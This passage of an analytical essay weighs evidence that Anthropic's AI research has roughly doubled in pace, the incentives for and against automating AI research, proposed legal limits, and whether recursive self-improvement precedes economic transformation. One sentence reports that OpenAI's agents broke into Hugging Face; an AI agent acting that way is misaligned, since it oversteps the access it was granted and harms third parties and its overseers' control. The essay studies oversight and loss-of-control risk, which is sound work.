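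Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, because a good explanation of what speeds up AI research would also help others speed it up. But the redactions make the published evidence weaker than the evidence METR used.

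### A doubling in benchmark progress

The published case for a speedup rests mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

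METR had scores for three later, unreleased models, which Anthropic finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. These scores made a lasting change to a faster trend look more likely than a single jump. The public models' scores alone could be explained by one jump, with Claude Mythos Preview, followed by a return to the old rate. A single jump is hard to tell from a faster trend at first. For example, a 9-point jump followed by gains of 10 points a year adds up to 19 points after one year, the same as a steady gain of 19 points a year. After two years, the totals are 29 and 38 points.

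The confidence interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa explains that the estimate also depends on an assumption about how difficulty is distributed across the benchmark tasks. Other assumptions give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fit the data about equally well.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the acceleration isn't real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make the lower figure misleading.

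The estimated acceleration also depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly. If Anthropic's normal rate was 13 points a year rather than 10, the recent rate of 19 is only about 1.5 times the normal rate.

The index also favours tasks with a clear goal and a result that a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's warning that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. Anthropic's index may favour checkable work even more than Epoch's does. Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), is that Anthropic's index contains more coding tasks and more tasks in which a model works through many steps with tools.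 Such tasks are the easiest to train models on, so scores on them could rise quickly while progress on other tasks barely speeds up.

METR also says 1.9 could be too low, because some growth rates seem to have risen again recently and growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in the models' real-world effects. After weighing all the evidence, including what was redacted, most of the team settled on about two. METR says it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

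These results were higher than many specialists had expected. METR itself thought that a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research has diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on compute, so the results do not seem to simply reflect what its staff expected. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies AI risk, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

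### Where the acceleration came from

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the most obvious alternative explanation, did not cause the acceleration. It had Anthropic's training compute figures for many parts of model development. If compute keeps growing at the same exponential rate, scores should keep rising at the same rate. For compute alone to make scores rise almost twice as fast, it would have to double almost twice as often.

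This finding counters only part of the sceptics' argument that Anthropic simply spent more on chips, because it applies only to training compute. Anthropic may also have had more chips for experiments and for running AI agents, and it had more people. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the acceleration. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they could try far more ideas.

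METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, and that other factors played a large role in late 2025. The 80% estimate is subjective and very uncertain. Measuring AI's share would require knowing how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about that.

The 80% also refers only to the increase in speed, not to all of Anthropic's progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase and everything else, including hiring, for 0.2, so AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8.

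METR also looked for anything that might soon halt progress. It examined records of algorithmic efficiency, of how much models learned from a given amount of data, and of how well Anthropic used its chips, along with forecasts for a future model. It saw no strong diminishing returns and no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It concluded that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration.

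This is weaker than it may sound. METR changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in its current view. Anthropic also redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't tell how close any of the limits might be. And a bottleneck could keep progress from speeding up further without stopping it, for instance if researchers had to wait longer for chips.

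### Why Anthropic's own estimates were lower

Anthropic had already published lower figures. In its August 2026 Risk Report, it said that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, as Benzinga (2026) reported. The private version, which METR read, was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was a speed-up of just below two. The company considered a figure above two plausible, also by Brinsa's account, but thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

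METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day as its main assessment. The review concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, but a reader who sees "less than two" might imagine something like 1.3.

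In September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 with a system card, a document describing the model's abilities and risks. The card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more but reported no sustained doubling attributable to AI. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave a figure of 1.7. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes data from newer, unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains.

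METR's result is compatible with the Opus 5.5 card's conclusion that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of the pace. If the pace rose to 1.9 times its old level and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times, which is short of a doubling. But if the pace actually tripled, the same calculation gives 2.6, and the card's conclusion would be wrong. METR's range includes both possibilities.

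On 5 November McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed of its progress "in the coming weeks". It is unclear whether that analysis has appeared. On 10 November Anthropic announced in a stock market filing that it had met a threshold in its safety policy for AI doubling the pace of progress. But *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing's explanation that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed from current ones. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, states that this model has probably not met the threshold. So the filing contains no new measurement confirming a doubling.

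### Twelvefold productivity and twofold progress

Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, they estimated in October that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people voted with emoji reactions and put little effort into their answers.

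Even if every employee's answer was accurate, the company's models wouldn't improve 12 times as fast. Suppose one round of research takes 100 days. People spend 40 of them planning, writing code and analysing results, and the other 60 waiting for experiments and training runs. If AI makes the people 12 times as fast, their part takes just over 3 days and the whole round takes about 63, which makes the company's research about 1.6 times as fast. Even if their part took no time at all, research would be only about 1.7 times as fast.

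Now suppose that research produces half of the improvement in the company's models, and the other half comes from training compute, which keeps growing at its old rate. A twelvefold gain for each person, which makes research 1.6 times as fast, then makes the models improve only about 1.3 times as fast.

The real effect could be larger, because researchers can also use the time they save to choose better experiments or try ideas they would have skipped. By the same arithmetic, if AI raised the pace of improvement to 1.7 times its old level, and half of the original pace came from compute, then research itself must have become about 2.4 times as fast. METR's estimate is therefore consistent with research having sped up well beyond the speed-up in model improvement.

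Self-reports may also be wrong about how much AI speeds up individual people. In a 2025 trial by METR, Joel Becker and colleagues had 16 experienced developers work on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and decided at random whether the developers could use AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

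That trial tested the tools of early 2025 and is no longer a good guide to how much AI helps. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes newer data suggesting that AI now speeds developers up, but also reports that this kind of trial has become unreliable, partly because many developers no longer want to do tasks without AI. If the people who gain most refuse to take part, or hold back the tasks on which AI would help most, the trial underestimates the gain. The original trial is still a good reason to be wary of people's own sense of how productive they are.

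METR (2026) had the same concern in May, when its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined a staff survey that Anthropic had used in an earlier risk report. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample of 16 people, its coarse questions and their framing.

Claims that AI makes people several times as productive are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes interpreting this strictly, to mean that Anthropic would be just as well off if it lost all AI assistance but its technical employees could do four hours of work in every hour, including in meetings and when thinking. The essay calls a gain that large very unlikely. Employees may instead have been thinking of how quickly they finish the tasks they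 now give to AI, some of which they would never have bothered to do by hand.

Counting code avoids relying on how productive people feel. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers each added eight times as much code per day to its software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

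Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, nevertheless argues that the figure implies a large gain. He finds that if a line of code is as useful as before, coding agents alone more than double each researcher's total output in every standard economic model he tried. Others at METR disagree. His assumption about the code matters because if AI writes twice as many lines to do the same job, an eightfold gain shrinks to a fourfold one. His estimate also covers only the output of individual researchers, and their work must still go through experiments and training runs before it produces a better model.

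### Research that AI leads

Companies have also tried to measure how much of the research AI does, which differs from how fast the research goes. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate which work Claude had led.

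If Claude does a larger share of the tasks, research doesn't necessarily speed up. If Claude takes over a quarter of the tasks but does them no faster than people did, and those people have nothing else useful to do, the company gains no speed. But if Claude takes over a few tasks that were holding up everything else, even a small share could speed up research a lot.

Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's figures and found that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, and that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year. This forecast depends on the remaining tasks being about as easy to automate as the first ones. Companies will probably hand over the easiest tasks first, so growth from 1% to 26% is not strong evidence that the last 26% will be automated as quickly.

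OpenAI's main claim, made in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), is that it has built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and direct the work. Help Net Security reported the same month that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

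According to thezvi, in *AI #196*, OpenAI has also released figures on how its models' perplexity after pretraining has improved over time, and suggested using this measure to pace AI development. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so a lower value is better. Other developers could compare OpenAI's trend with their own. The measure doesn't depend on employees' impressions, but it misses everything a model learns after pretraining, including much of its skill at long tasks.

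AI has improved most clearly at research tasks that a program can score. Anthropic regularly asks its new models to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports, from company figures it says are unaudited, that Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025 and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This is useful work, but the goal is fixed and the model can check its progress at every step.

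The results are much worse when someone has to judge the quality of the research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the two papers rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the cases with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

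Two case studies can't show how often agents fail at research, and Anthropic had more capable models by October. The original authors might also have favored their own approach. Still, the study directly tests whether AI can take a research question all the way to a result that specialists accept, which neither benchmark scores nor the amount of code can show. Even in ordinary programming, passing a test doesn't guarantee good work. METR's *Notes* describe a March 2026 study in which software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's tests.

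The failures in this study are consistent with a large speed-up at Anthropic. If agents can do the engineering but often misjudge what is worth doing or what the results mean, they can still save a lot of time for researchers who make those judgements themselves. Anthropic's employees described their work to METR in a similar way. They said that AI mainly assists people and can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though they saw "signs of life" suggesting that it soon could.

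So the evidence clearly establishes only the first degree of RSI, in which AI assists researchers. It does not show that AI could do all the research at equal cost, let alone that it already does. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that AI couldn't yet develop the next model by itself but might soon be able to, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

A doubled pace doesn't show that the acceleration is self-sustaining either, because Anthropic was still hiring and using more compute. If it were self-sustaining, the pace would keep rising even if Anthropic stopped hiring and adding compute. AI assistance could instead double the pace once without raising it further. By Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation, each new ECI point also added less to research than the 15% needed for self-sustaining acceleration.

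## Whether people could decline to build it

The claim that nobody will stop RSI usually rests on developers' incentives. Applied to full automation of AI research, the argument has four premises:

- Automated research is valuable to each developer.
- A developer that abstains loses ground to the others.
- Enough developers can pursue it that one abstention makes little difference.
- No authority can stop all of them.

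If all four premises are true, some developer will try to automate AI research. Whether anyone succeeds is a technical question, and the premises also have to stay true until the work is done.

### What developers gain

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. The company's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that automated research could make advanced AI cheaper, help solve alignment and strengthen defences against dangerous AI. But it also says that rapid RSI isn't "necessarily an outcome we should pursue", and that OpenAI doesn't yet know how to reach full RSI safely. According to *2027*, by the blogger therandomarchivist, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that his company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". He was describing researchers and models working together, which is still AI assistance.

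A developer can get much of the benefit while people still run the research, so the extra gain from removing them is what matters here. That gain grows as AI improves. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and people spend 20 of them deciding what to try and what the results mean. If an AI made those decisions instantly, the project would take 80 days, making it 1.25 times as fast. If AI had already cut the other 80 days to 8, removing the people would shorten the project from 28 days to 8, making it 3.5 times as fast.

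This assumes that the AI decides as well as the people did. If it chooses bad experiments, quick decisions help little. Developers today therefore have only a modest incentive to remove people, but that incentive could become very strong once AI has good research judgement.

### What a developer loses by abstaining

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that AI developers increasingly believe they may soon need to slow down, but that any one of them would lose too much by doing so alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both are better off if neither defects than if both do. Suppose two laboratories get 3 points each if both slow down and 2 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each laboratory gains a point by racing, whatever the other does.

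The game changes if racing is dangerous enough to the laboratory that does it. Suppose the risk of losing control of its AI lowers the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2.5, and the payoff when both race from 2 to 1.5. A laboratory should still race if the other does, but it should now slow down if the other slows down. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each laboratory will slow down if it has good evidence that the other is doing so, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would still race unless someone punished it for racing.

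Which game describes AI development depends partly on how dangerous developers think RSI is. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a voluntary slowdown, according to The Indian Express. We would expect this in an assurance game, but a laboratory that planned to cheat would also support the call, so the developers' public support doesn't show which game they are in.

The competitive effect of a short delay is easier to estimate. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, which Amodei called "very substantial" (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). He also wrote that the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan repost. A six-week delay could halve the lead of a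 developer that is three months ahead.

A developer can evidently survive a delay of a few months, though. Amodei has said that Anthropic gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back its Mythos model from February to June, as Tech Trenches recounts. The company still had a record-breaking stock market debut in November. Abstaining for years would do a developer much more harm if competitors' gains compounded in the meantime.

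### Who could build it, and who could stop them

Few organisations have enough chips and expertise to compete at the frontier, which makes restraint easier to organise. But that number may grow as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given capability falls 2.5-fold a year, roughly the rate Cunningham and colleagues report on one measure, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,000 in five years. Restraint among today's leaders would then no longer be enough to prevent recursive self-improvement.

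Governments have some power to stop AI developers, at least American ones. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities. These measures restricted access to finished models. Restricting research inside a company would be harder, and would also require cooperation from other countries, above all China.

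It is more plausible that no authority *will* stop them. President Trump and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, both disagreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown. Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Freedom Bunker. This is the argument about abstaining developers applied to countries, and it assumes that being first brings a lasting advantage. Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers use, so it would probably lose sales if they slowed down. But what governments will choose is much less certain than what they can do, because an election or a serious accident could change their minds.

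### The technological completion conjecture

Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, makes a different argument for inevitability in its essay "The future of AI is already written", one that doesn't depend on who holds power or what developers want this year. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago criticises the essay and argues that people can still choose to develop some technologies ahead of others.

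In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposes the technological completion conjecture, which holds that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If nobody funds the direct route to a capability, other advances may open an indirect route, or make the direct one so easy that even a tiny effort succeeds. The conjecture implies that somebody will eventually have an AI system that can do AI research without people, if such a system is possible.

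That conclusion depends on development efforts continuing. A global catastrophe or a permanent halt to research could end them, and the conjecture would then not apply.

A ban on automated AI research alone wouldn't trigger this proviso, because science and technology in general would continue. Under the conjecture, such a ban would eventually fail as progress in computing and neuroscience made the forbidden system easier to build. If the ban held forever, the conjecture would be false. Bostrom acknowledges that some important capability might never be developed even though research continues. He also says a capability might be possible but too difficult to reach, however long people try.

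Even if the conjecture is true, it is weaker than the usual claim that RSI is inevitable. It gives no date, so it allows a delay of 200 years. Bostrom also points out that obtaining a capability doesn't mean using it. At most, the conjecture supports the claim that RSI will reach its second degree, in which AI could do all the research.

### Technologies that people declined

History gives some evidence on whether people can hold back from a valuable technology. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) lists many possible cases of such restraint, including nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons and an early Soviet version of the internet. States began or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

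Maas argues that we underestimate how often people decline to build a technology. The weapons that states rejected are less well known than the ones they built, and people tend to assume in hindsight that a rejected technology could never have worked. But as he acknowledges, some projects ended because they looked unworkable or too expensive, and those cases are weak evidence about whether people can resist a technology that works and is profitable.

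The research group AI Impacts looks for better tests in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects cases where somebody could have expected substantial value from a technology but held back because it would harm others. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa 2023) discusses geoengineering (here meaning the release of particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet), human challenge trials (in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine), and nuclear power.

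The table roughly compares two of these, along with nuclear weapons, with automated AI research.

| | Nuclear weapons | Geoengineering | Human challenge trials | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | High | $1–10 billion a year | Low | High, but earns money along the way |
| Visibility | Large facilities, though states can hide some | High once it begins | High, since trials need volunteers and approval | Data centres are visible, but the work inside them isn't |
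| Military value | Very high | Low | Low | Potentially very high |
| Verification | Inspectors can track nuclear material | Fairly easy at full scale | Easy through ethics boards | Hard, since permitted work uses the same chips |

Challenge trials are the closest parallel in one respect, because they also speed up research. Korzekwa estimates that they might have brought forward Covid vaccines by more than a month, saving many thousands of lives. Yet researchers ran the first Covid vaccine challenge trial only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. Ethical norms and review boards were enough to prevent earlier trials. But it isn't clear that a drug company could have captured much of the value of an earlier vaccine. AI developers expect to keep a large share of the value they create, so they have a stronger reason to resist restrictions.

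The history of geoengineering shows that restraint can be fragile. Geoengineering's benefits might be worth $1–10 trillion a year, but climate scientists and activists discouraged even small experiments. Then in 2006 an influential climate scientist published a paper on it, and within two years the number of papers on the topic had grown more than twentyfold. AI research is already a huge field, so a taboo would have to end work that many people have built careers on.

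Nuclear weapons are the best evidence that states can give up something of great military value. But a state's neighbours can often detect a weapons programme, and an unfinished bomb brings in no money. Maas notes that restraint has been easier when a technology takes a long time to develop and has no profitable uses along the way. AI differs because developers can sell each improved model.

The biggest difference between AI and these precedents may be how hard it is to verify restraint. People soon notice when someone starts building a nuclear power plant, but Korzekwa says it may be hard to distinguish a data centre training an AI from one updating a search engine. It would be harder still to tell whether people or AI systems had designed the training run. The precedents make lasting restraint conceivable, but none combines high private profits with work this hard to check.

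In one way, AI developers have more reason to hold back than the companies and states in AI Impacts' cases. A developer that lost control of its AI might suffer along with everyone else, so even a selfish developer has reason to be cautious.

### The slowdowns of 2026

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Its central complaint, quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, is that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not ask for a pause.

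OpenAI did pause some training that summer, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts) on its latest models intended for deployment. In September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

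OpenAI also published data on how its use of computing power changed after it tightened security for its Astra model on 7 August. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but about 85% of what this freed went to other models. So restricting one model can make it safer to develop without slowing research as a whole by much.

Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He still wanted to build the technology, partly because abstaining might leave it to authoritarian powers. Less than two months later, METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled.

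Other groups wanted governments to act on RSI directly. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), issued with two other organisations during the UN General Assembly, urged countries to limit it. Four days later, after several heads of state had jointly called for control of frontier models, the Future of Life Institute's policy director called for immediate limits on companies' use of RSI in *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026).

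On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and described what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily. Besides delaying pretraining, the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. It had also adopted a rule to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports. Amodei asked Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

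Outsiders have little way to check Anthropic's restraint. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date for pretraining or will see when it starts, and that Anthropic decides for itself when its safety work is good enough. But Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October stock market filing, where a false statement could have legal consequences. So the delay was probably real, although investors and the public have to trust Anthropic about its length.

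A more basic criticism is that Anthropic is still trying to stay at the frontier. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that the company is racing to superintelligence in the hope of spreading good safety practices, and that this encourages others to race too. The events of 2026 are good evidence that developers will accept delays of weeks, but no leading developer gave up automated research, and OpenAI kept its 2028 target.

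### What a limit could act on

RSI is harder to ban than a product, whose sale a government can forbid, because RSI is a way of working that developers already use in part. The computer scientist John Thickstun says in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) that researchers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. A law against all such feedback would forbid ordinary programming tools, but one that covered only full autonomy might not apply until no people were left in the process.

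*Iron Makes Iron*, written by an OpenAI employee, supports laws that keep people in practical control of AI development, but warns against policies that treat any use of AI to improve AI as a disease. The distinction is reasonable, but the boundary is hard to locate. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. The company could hand over the remaining human decisions one at a time, with no obvious point at which assistance became automation.

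A limit on autonomy could require people to approve certain decisions, such as starting a large training run. This would be easy to write into law, but approval can become a formality. A researcher who has to approve 480 experiments in an eight-hour day has one minute for each. The rule would therefore also have to specify how well people must understand what they approve and how often they may be asked.

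A limit on the share of research that AI does without people would address RSI more directly, but somebody would have to measure that share. Anthropic's figure of 26% for work that Claude "led" came from ratings by its own models. A company could stay below a legal cap of 50% by counting tasks differently or by giving people more tasks that didn't matter.

Compute is easier to count. A government could limit the chips available for training, experiments or running AI researchers. But a limit on total compute would also restrict research by humans, and if only one use were limited, developers might move chips to another, as happened at OpenAI. Better algorithms would also let developers do more with the same compute, so regulators would have to keep lowering the limit.

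Amodei's waiting period would instead limit how soon a new model can help build the next one. A 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year in which each model contributes to its successor, while a 14-day wait would allow up to 26. Neither limit would matter much while a generation takes many months to build, but a 90-day wait would slow development considerably if AI cut that time to a few weeks. Research wouldn't stop during the wait, because the previous model could continue it.

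Anthropic's version of the rule exempts work on safety, alignment and security, but Tech Trenches notes that the company itself decides what qualifies. That is a serious weakness, because many skills and tools are useful for both exempt and non-exempt work. OpenAI says an automated AI researcher could also be an automated alignment researcher, and the reverse is probably true. Independent evaluators inside the companies could check how they use the exemption, and Amodei wants the law to require such evaluators.

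A law in one country could work only for a while. Amodei estimates, according to Freedom Bunker, that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If each 90-day wait delayed American developers by the full 90 days, three generations of models would use up a nine-month lead. Developers would actually lose less time than that, since older models would keep working, but a US law would eventually need a matching commitment from China and some way to verify it.

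## The arguments for each order of arrival

If developers continue the work, AI may take over its own research before, after, or at about the same time as it transforms the wider economy. AI already assists researchers, which is the first degree of RSI, and the economy still looks much the same, so the disagreement is about full automation of AI research. Much of it depends on whether TAI means AI that could transform the economy or AI that has done so.

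### The case for RSI first

AI research is easier to hand over to AI than most work. Researchers do nearly all of it on computers, so an AI could do it without a robot body. A program can check many of the results, for example by measuring how fast code runs or how well a model predicts text. AI developers also own the data and tools, and they know the job well enough to teach it.

AI companies also don't need anyone else's agreement to have AI run more of their experiments, so they can start right away. A hospital that wanted to replace its doctors with AI, by contrast, would need a licence, insurance, willing patients and some way for the AI to examine them.

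Such a company can change how it works very quickly. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites OpenAI's figures for the 10% of its researchers who use AI most. They went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted in February 2026 that the leading laboratories' "workforces", counting AI agents, would grow from a few thousand to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands, beginning within a year or two.

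The best-known story in which recursive self-improvement comes first is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain trains its models to be good at AI research. An early model makes the company's algorithmic progress 50% faster. By March 2027, many copies of a superhuman programmer make it about four times as fast. By September, a model that outdoes the best human researchers makes it about 50 times as fast. The stock market has risen and junior programmers struggle to find work, but most of the economy hasn't changed much. Robot factories spread only later, directed by superintelligent systems.

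The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, uses two milestones for this sequence, which Zvi explains in *Quickly, There's No Time*. A Superhuman AI Researcher can take over AI research but may not be good at other work. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI could automate all white-collar work. Zvi expects the second to follow the first quickly, because the automated researcher would help to build it. The second milestone is defined by what the AI could do, so it remains uncertain how long firms would take to use it.

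Patel (2026) expects the same order in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. He thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most. Automated research would then make progress in a single year comparable to all the progress between GPT-3 and GPT-6, so AI would soon match the best experts in every field. He stresses that the AI at the start of this process needn't be generally capable. GPT-6, he says, can solve famous mathematical problems but can't do his video editor's job.

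### Narrow and broad capabilities

The gap between RSI and TAI could be long if AI research needs different abilities from the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues model this possibility by distinguishing between narrow and broad capabilities. Better algorithms improve both, but only narrow capability helps find even better ones.

The condition for self-sustaining acceleration in algorithmic efficiency therefore contains narrow capability and leaves broad capability out. Whether broad capability accelerates too depends on its pass-through, which is the percentage gain in broad capability from a 1% gain in efficiency. Broad capability accelerates if

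strength of the research loop + percentage change in pass-through for each 1% gain in efficiency > 1

The first term is the total effect of efficiency on the rate of discovery. This effect has to exceed 1 for efficiency itself to accelerate. The second term is negative if the pass-through shrinks as algorithms improve.

Suppose the research loop has a strength of 1.2, and each 1% gain in efficiency reduces the pass-through by 0.3%. Efficiency accelerates because 1.2 is above 1, but the growth of broad capability slows because 1.2 minus 0.3 is 0.9, which is below 1. After ten doublings, efficiency in the laboratory is growing four times as fast as at the start. But the pass-through has fallen to an eighth of its original value, so customers see broad capability growing only half as fast as at the start.

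Cunningham and colleagues suggest why the pass-through might shrink. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, so ordinary scaling might be enough to make AI superhuman at improving algorithms. It might not be enough for other practical work if there is too little data to learn from. Even a gain in broad capability raises output only if firms can use it.

However, ECI scores have risen by roughly the same amount with each doubling of training compute, over a very wide range. Cunningham and colleagues' best guess is therefore that algorithmic gains still add as much to overall capability as before. But these gains could be helping less with work that is harder to score, even if benchmark scores keep rising steadily.

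Patel's sequence depends on the pass-through staying high. He argues that it will, because learning algorithms tend to be useful far beyond the problem that prompted them. Researchers invented the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, but it also proved good at generating text and images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming problems, then found them useful in many other fields.

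However, a better learning algorithm still needs data. The web had plenty of pictures when people began to train transformers on images, but it has far fewer records of how a good nurse or site manager works. Patel replies that AI researchers can do much of the work on data themselves. A study he paid for compared training data and architectures from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining. The data improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic data, which don't require experts in other fields. This is useful evidence about pretraining on public datasets, but weaker evidence about jobs where hardly anyone has written down how the work is done.

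The line between narrow and broad is also less sharp than in the model. Cunningham and colleagues think a "narrow" acceleration could cover much of mathematics and programming as well as AI research, because all three are relatively easy to check. It would then affect the economy, though very unevenly. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt* argues that AI that does AI research would by default concentrate on whatever it can measure, which is another reason to expect uneven effects.

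### The case for TAI first

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) that weaker AI systems would change the world before the strongest ones existed. Many companies compete to build useful AI, and a system that is slower, more expensive or less reliable is easier to build than a better one. So somebody will probably build an AI with a large effect before anyone builds one with an enormous effect. For the same reason, he expected AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that is excellent at it.

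Christiano turned the argument into a prediction that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% in recent decades. An economy growing that fast would already be going through something like an industrial revolution.

This argument is persuasive about the order in which people build things. But weaker AI can transform the economy first only if firms have time to adopt it before stronger AI takes over AI research. They may have less time because weaker AI also speeds up that research.

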